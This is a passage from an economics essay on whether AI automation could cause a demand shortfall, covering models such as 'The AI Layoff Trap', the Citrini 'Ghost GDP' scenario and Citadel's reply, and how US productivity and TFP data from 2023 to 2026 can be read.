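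Even with close substitutes, AI can raise or lower growth, because it increases capacity but reduces the share of output that is sold. Gries and Naudé find that GDP may shrink only if substitution is very easy.

The assumptions about saving are extreme. If owners spent half their income, or if their extra saving lowered interest rates and encouraged investment, the sold share would fall by less or not at all. Gries and Naudé built the model partly to explain why productivity and wages were stagnating in 2018 despite progress in AI. That stagnation has since eased in the United States. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour grew by 2.3 percent a year between late 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019, even though labor's share reached a record low. Productivity might have grown faster with stronger demand, but it can grow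 even when labor's share is low.

Consumption can also fall for reasons other than a lack of demand. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy in which prices adjust until buyers take everything that firms produce. Automation still lowers consumption in a pessimistic scenario, where it makes existing equipment obsolete, hinders low-skilled workers from moving up, and benefits only a few owners. In an optimistic scenario with larger productivity gains and broader ownership, consumption, output and capital all rise. A rough comparison with US data places the current economy near the boundary between the two scenarios. A fall in consumption after a wave of automation therefore wouldn't by itself show that firms lacked buyers.

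### The AI Layoff Trap

One might expect firms to hold back if they can see that layoffs will cost them customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, show how competition can stop them from doing so. Their model has *N* identical firms in one industry, and each decides what share of its tasks to automate. The main quantities are:

- *w* is the wage for a task, *c* is the cost of having AI do it, and *s* = *w* − *c* is the saving.
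- λ is now the share of their income that workers spend on the industry's product.
- η is the share of lost wages that displaced workers recover through new jobs or government support.
- ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × *w* is the spending that the industry loses for each automated task.
- *k* measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate.

The firms share the industry's revenue equally. A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, *s*, but bears only ℓ / N of the lost spending, and its competitors bear the rest. As long as the results lie between 0 and 100 percent, the shares of tasks automated are:

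each firm's own choice = (s − ℓ/N) / k

best choice for all firms jointly = (s − ℓ) / k

excess automation = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k

In one of the paper's examples, AI costs 30 percent of the wage *w*, workers spend half their income on the product, and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost wages. Automating a task saves a firm 0.70*w* and reduces spending on the product by 0.5 × 0.7 × *w*, or 0.35*w*. With very many firms, each firm's share of the lost spending is close to zero. Each firm therefore automates 0.70*w* / *k* of its tasks, twice the 0.35*w* / *k* that would be best for the firms jointly.

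If *k* equals the wage, that means 70 percent of tasks instead of 35 percent. Two firms would each automate 52.5 percent and seven firms 65 percent, while a monopolist would stop at 35 percent because it bears the whole loss. Recognizing the problem doesn't help a firm, because even if it holds back, it still loses customers when its competitors lay off workers.

The next table applies the example to an industry with many firms and 1,000 tasks. Each task takes an hour, pays $10 and yields one unit of the product. Buyers other than the industry's workers spend $10,000.

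| Tasks automated | Units made and sold | Hours worked | Price | Total profit | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 | $15.00 | $5,000 | 1.00 |
| 35% (best for firms jointly) | 1,000 | 650 | $13.78 | $5,613 | 1.54 |
| 70% (firms' own choice) | 1,000 | 300 | $12.55 | $5,000 | 3.33 |

At 70 percent automation, the firms earn no more than they did before automating, and displaced workers are much worse off. But the industry makes and sells as many units as before, because the model assumes that AI and people produce the same amount per task and that the price falls until customers buy everything. With a deflator that reflects the lower price, real output doesn't change, and output per hour more than triples. Even if the deflator captured none of the price cut, measured output would fall by only 16 percent while hours fell by 70 percent, so the trap is a reason to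 worry about wages and profits but doesn't lower measured productivity.

Better AI makes the excess larger in this model, because each firm hopes to produce more and take sales from its competitors. The price then falls further. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that each dollar then buys more, so they don't claim that better AI makes people worse off overall.

The trap's effect on a whole economy depends on where the lost spending goes. The basic model assumes that owners buy none of the industry's product. In a version where further tasks are no harder to automate, total spending on the product stops falling if owners spend at least ℓ / s of their profits on it (half, in the example). Owners and AI suppliers can also spend their gains in other industries. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that looking at a single industry understates the problem, because layoffs in other industries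 also reduce its sales. But owners in those industries may buy its product too, so looking at a single industry could either understate or overstate the problem.

The sign of the effect depends on what happens to displaced workers. If they find better-paid jobs, η is above 1 and automation increases demand. Each firm then gets only part of the benefit, so firms automate too little. According to the paper, this is less likely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past typically suffered large, lasting losses of earnings.

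Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for falling profits alongside mass layoffs, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits. US data don't show this so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that nonfinancial corporations' profits per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. There could still be losses in industries with many small competitors, where the model predicts the most excess automation, even though total profits rose. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas claim to identify a vulnerability, not a crisis that has already begun.

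### When spending leaves the region

Automation can also trap firms in an outcome they would avoid if they could coordinate. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models local service firms, such as law offices and design studios, that all use AI. Some keep a full team of specialists, and others replace part of the team. A full team is a fixed cost, while AI fees rise with sales and go to a supplier outside the region.

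Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 90 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, and an automated firm keeps 70 cents but saves $30,000 a month in wages. The full team pays off if monthly sales are above $150,000, because the extra 20 cents per dollar then comes to more than $30,000. If every firm keeps its team, local workers spend enough for each firm to sell $160,000. If every firm automates, sales fall to $140,000. In both cases, no firm gains by switching alone. Every firm earns $16,000 a month more when all keep their teams, but once all have automated, a firm that rebuilt its team alone would earn $2,000 a month less.

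This differs from "The AI Layoff Trap", where a firm gains by automating regardless of what other firms do. Here, firms automate if they expect the local market to shrink and rebuild their teams if they expect it to grow. A temporary payment from automated firms to those with full teams could therefore be enough to restore the better outcome.

The mechanism is weaker for a whole country that has its own AI suppliers. Fees that go from Ohio to a company in California are still income in the United States. A country that imports most of its AI services is more like the region in the model, although foreign suppliers may spend some of the fees on that country's exports.

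### "Ghost GDP" and the accounting identity

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (CitriniResearch, 2026) brought the argument to a wide audience in February 2026. The investment research firm developed it with Alap Shah as an imaginary memo from June 2028, and calls it "a scenario, not a prediction." In it, companies replace white-collar workers with AI, the workers spend less, and companies respond to weaker sales by automating more. Output per hour booms at first, and commentators speak of "Ghost GDP," meaning output that appears in the national accounts but doesn't circulate through the economy. By the second quarter of 2027 real GDP is shrinking, and a year later unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and labor's share of GDP has fallen to 46 percent.

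In one example from the scenario, a company cuts its annual payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million that workers lose, $15 million becomes revenue for AI suppliers and the other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Because all of the $30 million goes to someone else, demand falls only if the recipients spend less of it than the workers did.

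The trading firm Citadel Securities replied two days later. Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) relies partly on the identity that statisticians use to divide up GDP:

Y = C + I + G + NX

Output (*Y*) is the sum of household consumption (*C*), investment (*I*), government spending (*G*) and net exports (*NX*), so if recorded output rises, at least one of the four must rise too. Citadel concludes that productivity and recorded output can't surge while aggregate demand collapses.

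A fair objection to the idea of Ghost GDP is that every dollar of recorded output has a matching expenditure. In CitriniResearch's boom, much of that expenditure is companies' spending on AI. But an increase in inventories of unsold goods also counts as expenditure. And output equals expenditure at any level of output, so the equality doesn't imply that people will buy everything the economy could produce.

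The country from the start of this section illustrates both points. After automation, it can produce $1,050 billion worth of output, and firms plan to invest $230 billion except where the table gives a different figure. Hourly wages don't change.

| What firms do | Consumption | Planned investment | Added to inventories | Output | Output per hour (before automation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
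| Invest enough to fill the gap | 750 | 300 | 0 | 1,050 | 126 |
| Produce at capacity and store what they can't sell | 750 | 230 | 70 | 1,050 | 126 |
| Cut production but keep their remaining staff | 680 | 230 | 0 | 910 | 109 |
| Cut production and hours in step | 575 | 230 | 0 | 805 | 126 |

The identity holds in every row. In the last row, output is 23 percent below potential, because each cut in production reduces someone's income and therefore consumption. Output per hour is still as high as in the first row, since employers have cut hours in proportion to production. Someone who looked only at labor productivity would conclude that the automation had succeeded. TFP would reveal more of the slump, because idle servers and machines still count as capital. If firms keep their remaining staff instead, output per hour is lower, but those workers' wages support consumption and the slump is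 milder.

The two slumps in the table are worst cases, because neither investment nor prices respond. Citadel Securities accepts that automation could cause a sustained contraction if labor income fell and investment, government transfers and foreign demand didn't make up for it. The disagreement is therefore about the third premise. Citadel argues that a lasting fall in demand would take almost complete automation of work, hardly any new investment and no government response. That may be true of a permanent collapse, but a recession could start from much less. In the example, moving a tenth of national income from workers to owners opened a gap of about 7 percent of potential output.

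### What could fill the gap

Gerard MacDonell, the founder of Front Harbor Macro Research, makes a simpler case against the scenario. He says that production generates income, and that whoever receives this income is likely to spend it (quoted in Cingari, 2026, *Economists Challenge Citrini's AI Doom Thesis, Call It 'Allegorical'*). Several forces affect how likely they are to spend it, and how soon.

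**Lower prices.** Cheaper production lets firms cut prices, so customers can buy more with the same money. In the AI Layoff Trap, lower prices are enough for firms to sell everything they produce. But prices may fall slowly, and debts don't fall with them. Suppose a homeowner earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,000 on her mortgage. If her pay and all prices fall by a sixth, she has $3,000 left after the mortgage instead of $4,000. Even at the lower prices, that buys 10 percent less than the $4,000 did. CitriniResearch's scenario relies heavily on this kind of strain on US households, which owe about $13 trillion on their mortgages.

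Owners who don't consume their profits may invest them in equipment or buildings. Citadel Securities puts such spending on AI at $650 billion, or about 2 percent of US GDP. This spending is current demand whether or not the AI turns out to be useful. But investment also adds capacity, so it can't fill the gap in demand indefinitely unless someone eventually buys what the new capacity produces.

In the example, owners could fill the whole $70 billion gap by spending 63 percent of their income instead of 50 percent. The gap would also be smaller if automation mostly displaced high earners, as in CitriniResearch's scenario, because they usually save more than other workers and often own shares. But CitriniResearch notes that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, so relatively few layoffs could cause a large drop in sales.

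Past waves of automation created jobs that hadn't existed before. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), labor's share of income dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks for people appear, or about 60 percent if new tasks balance automation. CitriniResearch objects that AI could do most of the new jobs too. Past experience can't resolve this question, because earlier machines couldn't learn such a wide range of work.

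**Transfers.** A government can tax owners and give the money to workers. In the example, each $100 transferred raises consumption by $45, so filling the gap would take about $156 billion a year. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a universal basic income wouldn't change how much firms automate. It would still support demand. Governments that rely on taxing wages would lose revenue just as they needed to spend more. In CitriniResearch's scenario, US federal revenue is 12 percent below projections by early 2028, and politicians argue over a tax on AI computing to pay for transfers.

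A central bank can cut interest rates to encourage people to buy houses and firms to invest. MacDonell argues that the Federal Reserve has room to do this and that the United States is far from a liquidity trap, in which rates are so low that cutting them no longer helps. CitriniResearch replies that even with cheap credit, an AI agent costing $200 a month can do the work of a manager earning $180,000 a year. But lower rates could still raise spending elsewhere, even if the manager loses that job. A more serious problem is that lower rates may also help firms pay for more automation. Regions like the one in Banerjee and Wang's model also can't set their own interest rates.

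A central bank can cut rates within weeks, and a government can send out payments within months, but new occupations may take decades to employ large numbers of people. A demand shortfall is therefore most likely if firms automate quickly and policymakers react slowly. In the third quarter of 2026, US output was 2.6 percent higher than a year earlier, with almost no increase in hours worked. We would expect this if other spending has kept up with automation so far, but it doesn't rule out that the economy could have produced and sold more.

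## Measuring AI's effect on growth while demand is changing

Suppose AI makes businesses 1 percent more efficient in a year, while weak demand lowers the utilization of their workers and machines by 1.5 percent. If nothing else changes, measured TFP falls by 0.5 percent. An economist looking only at that figure would see no gain from AI, even though the same inputs could now produce 1 percent more at normal intensity. A boom can cause the opposite mistake, because higher utilization raises measured TFP even if AI has not made businesses more efficient.

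measured TFP growth = AI's effect on efficiency + other changes in efficiency + change in utilization

| Situation | AI's effect | Change in utilization | Measured TFP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand hides a gain from AI | +1.0% | −1.5% | −0.5% |
| A boom exaggerates the gain | +1.0% | +1.5% | +2.5% |
| A boom looks like a gain from AI | 0% | +1.5% | +1.5% |

Subtracting the change in utilization works only if that change is estimated accurately. In the first row, an economist who thinks utilization fell by 1 percent instead of 1.5 will put AI's gain at 0.5 percent, half its true size.

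AI can also raise TFP by less than it raises efficiency at first, if firms use their staff and machines less until sales catch up. Estimates by Basu and his co-authors show this pattern for earlier technologies.

### US productivity from 2023 to 2026

In August 2026, the San Francisco Fed estimated that TFP in the US business sector had risen by 1.1 percent in the year to the second quarter. Utilization had risen by about 1.5 percent, so utilization-adjusted TFP had fallen by 0.42 percent.

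| Percent change at an annual rate | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.55 | 2.33 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 2.04 |
| TFP | 3.52 | 1.02 | 0.18 | −0.34 | 1.10 |
| Utilization | 1.16 | 0.72 | 2.32 | 1.85 | 1.51 |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35 | 0.30 | −2.13 | −2.19 | −0.42 |

Taken literally, the table means that US technology got worse at a rate of about 2 percent a year in the first half of 2026, which is hard to believe. Output grew slowly in those two quarters, so a spending boom doesn't obviously explain the jump in utilization.

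The adjustment may be part of the problem, because it infers utilization from hours per worker. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, cite early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. Young people are more likely to work part time, so hiring fewer of them raises average hours per worker, as dismissing part-timers did in Spain after 2007. The adjustment would then treat the longer average hours as higher utilization and subtract too much from TFP.

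Firms may also be doing work that the statistics don't record. Suppose 3 of a bank's 100 employees stop serving customers and spend a year reorganizing the bank's work around AI. Their hours still count as labor, but the better organization they create mostly doesn't count as output, so the bank's measured productivity falls by about 3 percent until the changes raise output.

Finally, the government has revised its output figures since August. At the start of September, its estimate of second-quarter GDP growth was 1.5 percent. By late November it was 2.2 percent, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). If the whole revision is in the business sector and nothing else has changed, adjusted TFP fell by about 0.2 percent over the year instead of 0.42 percent.

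A longer period gives a slightly better result for technology. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) uses the same San Francisco Fed data to break down growth in output per hour since the start of 2023. The last row below is the difference between the first two.

| Percent per year | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | Early 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
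| Part from better technology (utilization-adjusted TFP) | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Part from capital, utilization and workforce skills | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Since 2023, capital deepening and higher utilization together have contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly twice as much as between 2005 and 2022. That leaves about 0.5 points for a more skilled and experienced workforce. Output per hour has grown one point faster than before, but technology accounts for only 0.2 points of the difference.

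AI could still have contributed more than 0.2 points, because servers and software count as capital. Li doesn't say how much of the 1.3 points came from capital and how much from utilization. The split matters because if demand weakens, firms will still have the servers, but utilization would probably fall.

Capital deepening can also speed up because hours grow more slowly, even if firms invest no more than before. Suppose capital grows by 3 percent a year throughout, but growth in hours slows from 1.5 to 0.2 percent. Capital per hour then grows by 2.8 percent a year instead of 1.5. With a capital share of 0.4, this adds about 0.5 percentage points to labor productivity growth.

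*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the pickup in productivity growth since 2022 mainly to the end of labor hoarding. Firms had kept too many workers in 2020 and 2021, and as they worked off the surplus, hours grew more slowly and output per hour rose. The industries that had kept the most surplus workers later had the sharpest slowdown in hours. Six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, didn't predict which industries' hours slowed.

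This fits 2022 and 2023 better than 2026. In Fair's simulation of an earlier period, employers cut half of their excess hours within about two quarters, so employers are probably not still working off a surplus from 2021. Li also points out that the unemployment rate has stayed near 4.1 percent since late 2024, which suggests that growth in the supply of workers has slowed along with growth in demand for them. In that case, hours would have grown slowly even without labor hoarding.

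Misjudging why productivity growth sped up could throw off federal budget forecasts. In February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline forecast for the first time. CSIS calculates that the federal government would borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than forecast if the part of the speedup that came from slower growth in hours worked fully reversed.

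### The third quarter of 2026

Output per hour grew 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the highest rate since the third quarter of 2020. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had first reported 3.6 percent. It then raised its estimate of output growth by 1.2 percentage points and lowered its estimate of growth in hours by 0.1 point, so almost all of the revision came from output.

Brown reports that the government raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent because of stronger consumer spending and business investment, including the construction of AI infrastructure and purchases of software. Private demand, excluding trade and inventories, grew at a 5.8 percent rate. Some of the improvement in measured productivity therefore reflected how much firms were spending on AI, and that spending is weak evidence that AI was making anyone more efficient.

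One quarter can't show AI's effect because that effect is small compared with the noise. Mutikani (2026) notes in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* that the quarterly figures are volatile. If AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, it raises productivity by only about 0.1 percent in a single quarter, while the revision alone changed the estimated level of productivity by about 0.3 percent. Firms may also have met the extra demand by using their staff more intensively, and the August utilization figures don't cover this quarter. Over the whole year, productivity grew by 2.4 percent.

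Productivity growth also varied widely across sectors. Output per hour rose at a rate of 8.9 percent in nonfinancial corporations but fell by 0.5 percent in manufacturing, where BLS had first reported a small gain.

### Evidence from industries that use AI

The strongest evidence for an AI effect comes from the information sector, which includes software, telecommunications and data centers. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026), real output per worker there grew by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with an average of 7.7 percent a year since 2010. In the whole economy, output per worker grew by 2.2 percent.

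The sector employs only 1.8 percent of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so it makes up roughly 7 percent of output. If the sector grew 6 points faster than usual, it would add about 0.4 points to growth in national output per worker, which is a large increase.

However, the information sector sells AI as well as using it. A data center needs few staff, so when customers rent more servers, output per worker rises even if AI does none of the staff's work. That gain comes from more capital and more customers. Productivity growth also differs between industries within the sector. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026), output per hour in 2025 rose 12.9 percent at software publishers but fell 10.8 percent at wired telecommunications companies.

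Comparisons across industries give mixed results. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries that had adopted more AI tended to have faster productivity growth, but that AI adoption explained little of the national pickup. Li found that professional services, a heavy user of AI, contributed more to national productivity growth than before the pandemic, while information, finance and education did not. Soto and colleagues also found faster growth in industries with high exposure to AI, but the gap existed before generative AI spread, so we would want to see it widen before crediting AI.

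Earlier research at the St. Louis Fed estimated that generative AI had raised economy-wide productivity by 1.1 percent between 2022 and late 2024 (Fortune, 2026). Productivity grew by 1.6 percent in 2023 and 2.3 percent in 2024, so AI would account for more than a quarter of the total, though Fortune calls the gain modest.

Federal Reserve Board staff are more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI's effect on national productivity seems small so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects things that happened before generative AI became common. They still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

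The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into long periods of fast and slow productivity growth and estimates the probability that the economy is now in a fast one. With data to the end of 2025, that probability was 57 percent based on labor productivity but only 21 percent based on utilization-adjusted TFP. We would expect this difference if capital deepening and utilization explain most of the recent gains. Neither figure directly measures AI's effect, since the model uses only the rate of productivity growth.

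### Data centers as spending and as capital

AI affects growth in two ways that are easy to confuse. While a company builds a data center, its spending adds to demand for concrete, cooling equipment and electricians. Once the center opens, it is capital that can produce computing for years. Both the spending and the capital can raise measured productivity. Even before the center produces any computing, a builder whose crews would otherwise be waiting for work gets more done per hour.

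The two effects also differ in timing. In the example below, the rest of the economy produces a steady $30,000 billion a year, all the data centers are American-made, and they don't wear out.

| Year | Spending on data centers (billions) | Effect on GDP growth | Data centers built so far (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | — | $200 |
| 2 | $300 | +0.3 points | $500 |
| 3 | $300 | 0 | $800 |
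| 4 | $150 | −0.5 points | $950 |

Spending adds to growth only while it is rising. In year 4 it reduces growth, although the country has more computing capacity than ever. If the slump in construction also leaves builders and equipment makers idle, measured TFP could fall just as AI becomes more useful to everyone else.

Much of the equipment is imported. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported servers, US output rises by only $4 billion during construction. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment added meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, with software and computer equipment contributing most. But the net effect varied a lot between quarters, because sharp rises in imports offset much of the investment in some of them. Their estimate is approximate because the national accounts have no separate category for AI. *Artificial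 Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) describes in more detail how AI appears in those accounts.

When the center opens, growth accounting attributes most of its output to capital. Suppose the servers and building cost $2.5 billion a year in depreciation and financing, and the center sells just enough computing to cover this and its wages. Labor productivity rises, but TFP doesn't, because the extra output only matches the extra inputs. TFP rises if customers use the computing to produce output worth more than they paid for it. AI could therefore add a good deal to growth through capital deepening while adjusted TFP hardly changes.

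Federal Reserve officials seem more certain about AI's effect on demand than about its effect on capacity. In November 2026, Mary Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, described the US economy as in "a technology-driven growth boom," but said that AI's effect on productivity didn't yet look as large as electrification's (Daly 2026, *Keynote Remarks by Mary C. Daly at SIEPR's Policy Forum*). In the St. Louis Fed speech *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*, the speaker said that AI investment was clearly stimulating demand but treated its effect on supply as an open question.

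### Unsold computing time

An hour of computing that nobody buys cannot be sold later. Suppose a data center can sell 100 million chip-hours a year at $2 each. If it sells them all, it takes in $200 million and spends $20 million on electricity, so it adds $180 million of value. If demand weakens and it sells only 70 million, it takes in $140 million, spends $14 million on electricity and adds $126 million of value, 30 percent less.

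The chips still count as capital, and the technicians work their usual shifts, so the center's TFP also falls by 30 percent. As with the half-empty restaurant, the standard utilization adjustment would not correct for this, so the loss would look like worse technology.

If the operator instead cuts its price to $1.40 and sells all 100 million chip-hours, real output doesn't fall, provided the deflator is accurate. Alternatively, the operator could use the spare chips to train a new model. National accounts have treated research and development as investment since a 2008 revision of the international standard, so training could count as output even if no customer wants the model, much like unsold goods in a warehouse.

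Unsold AI computing could still have only a modest effect on measured GDP. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, published by the Bank of Canada, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate the market value of US AI computing at $219 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.7 percent of GDP. If 30 percent of it had gone unused and unsold, GDP would have been about 0.2 percent lower. That is still as large as the entire improvement in technology growth since 2023 in Li's figures. The effect could be larger today, because the value of AI computing more than doubled in both 2024 and 2025.

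There is little sign of such a glut so far. Korinek and McKelvey mention rising prices for computing, and Carollo and colleagues report that demand for data centers has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs. But companies plan data centers years in advance, so a fall in demand could leave them with more capacity than they can sell.

### AI output that the accounts may undervalue

National accounts could also understate AI's contribution when every chip is in use. If customers get much better answers for the same money and the price index doesn't reflect the improvement, recorded output is too low. When computing time goes unsold, however, recorded output is low because the data center has produced less. More customers would solve that problem, but correcting undervalued output requires better price indexes.

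Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much AI output has grown after adjusting for quality. They start with the electricity that data centers use, work out how many hours each type of chip could run on it, and multiply those hours by rental prices. Then they adjust for better software. For answers to users, they do this by tracking the lowest price of a model at each level of performance on standard tests. That price fell by about 97 percent a year. Models also gave longer answers, so the cost of a comparable result fell by less, about 94 percent a year. A dollar therefore bought roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier.

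| US AI production | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending on computing | 145% | 142% |
| Growth in computing capacity used | 212% | 214% |
| Growth in quality-adjusted output | 2,290% | 2,271% |

These growth rates don't carry over to GDP, because firms buy much of this AI as an input. Suppose a law firm pays $1,000 a month for an AI service, and a year later the same $1,000 buys a service 16 times as good by this measure. GDP shouldn't change unless the firm's clients get more or better legal work. If statisticians recorded more output at the AI company, they would also have to record an equal increase in the law firm's purchases, and the two would cancel.

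Korinek and McKelvey calculate an upper bound by assuming that all the quality gains passed into final output. Real GDP growth would then have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. The true figure is probably far lower, since 4 points is more than the economy's entire recorded growth in a normal year. They don't claim that errors in measuring AI materially affect GDP figures today, and they cite earlier research that found similar problems with the internet were too small to explain the productivity slowdown of the time.

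Performance on tests is also a poor guide to value. The blog Conversable Economist points out that beyond a certain point, more speed and power may be worth less and less to users. Someone who uses AI to write short emails gains little from a model that can also solve research problems in mathematics. But many people use AI for free, and sales figures don't include what it is worth to them.

Korinek and McKelvey are mainly concerned about the future. Better semiconductors helped people work, so the gains were limited by how much people could do with them. AI may replace human work directly. Growth in its capacity could then have a much larger effect on output, and errors in measuring that capacity could matter much more.

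### The 1990s boom

Economists had similar trouble in the late 1990s, when computers and the internet spread during a boom in demand. In 2000, Robert Gordon attributed part of the speedup in US productivity growth to the business cycle. If he was right, that part should have disappeared when demand weakened after 2000.

Instead, productivity growth stayed high. Li's figures show output per hour growing by an average of 3.3 percent a year from 1996 to 2004, a period that includes the 2001 recession. These figures alone don't refute Gordon's view, because layoffs could have replaced the boom as a temporary source of growth. CSIS notes that output per hour jumped after the recession as employers cut labor faster than output fell. But adjusted TFP also grew by 2 percent a year over the whole period, four times as fast as in the years that followed. Gordon seems to have been too pessimistic about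 how long the gains would last, though utilization may well have raised productivity in the late 1990s.

The speedup was also hard to recognize while it was happening. When the San Francisco Fed's researchers gave their model only data up to 1997, it showed a rising probability of a fast period, but one still far from certainty. Labor productivity gave a more optimistic signal than adjusted TFP, as it does now. Recognizing the speedup was even harder for economists at the time, because they had only early estimates that statisticians later revised.

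CSIS rejects the comparison because US output grew by about 5 percent a year from 1995 to 2000, compared with a norm of 3 percent, whereas the recent pickup in productivity has come mainly from slower growth in hours. This difference is real, but it doesn't rule out better technology. When fewer people join the workforce, output can grow at its old pace only if each hour produces more. If hours grew 1 point more slowly and technology improved 1 point faster, output growth would stay steady and productivity would rise faster, much as in the recent data.

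A fall in demand could help distinguish between the explanations, as it partly did after 2000. Output per hour would be a poor measure because layoffs can raise it. Adjusted TFP would be better, but economists would need to measure how many chips were running as well as how many hours people worked. Otherwise, if data centers were idle, they could wrongly conclude that AI had not raised productivity.
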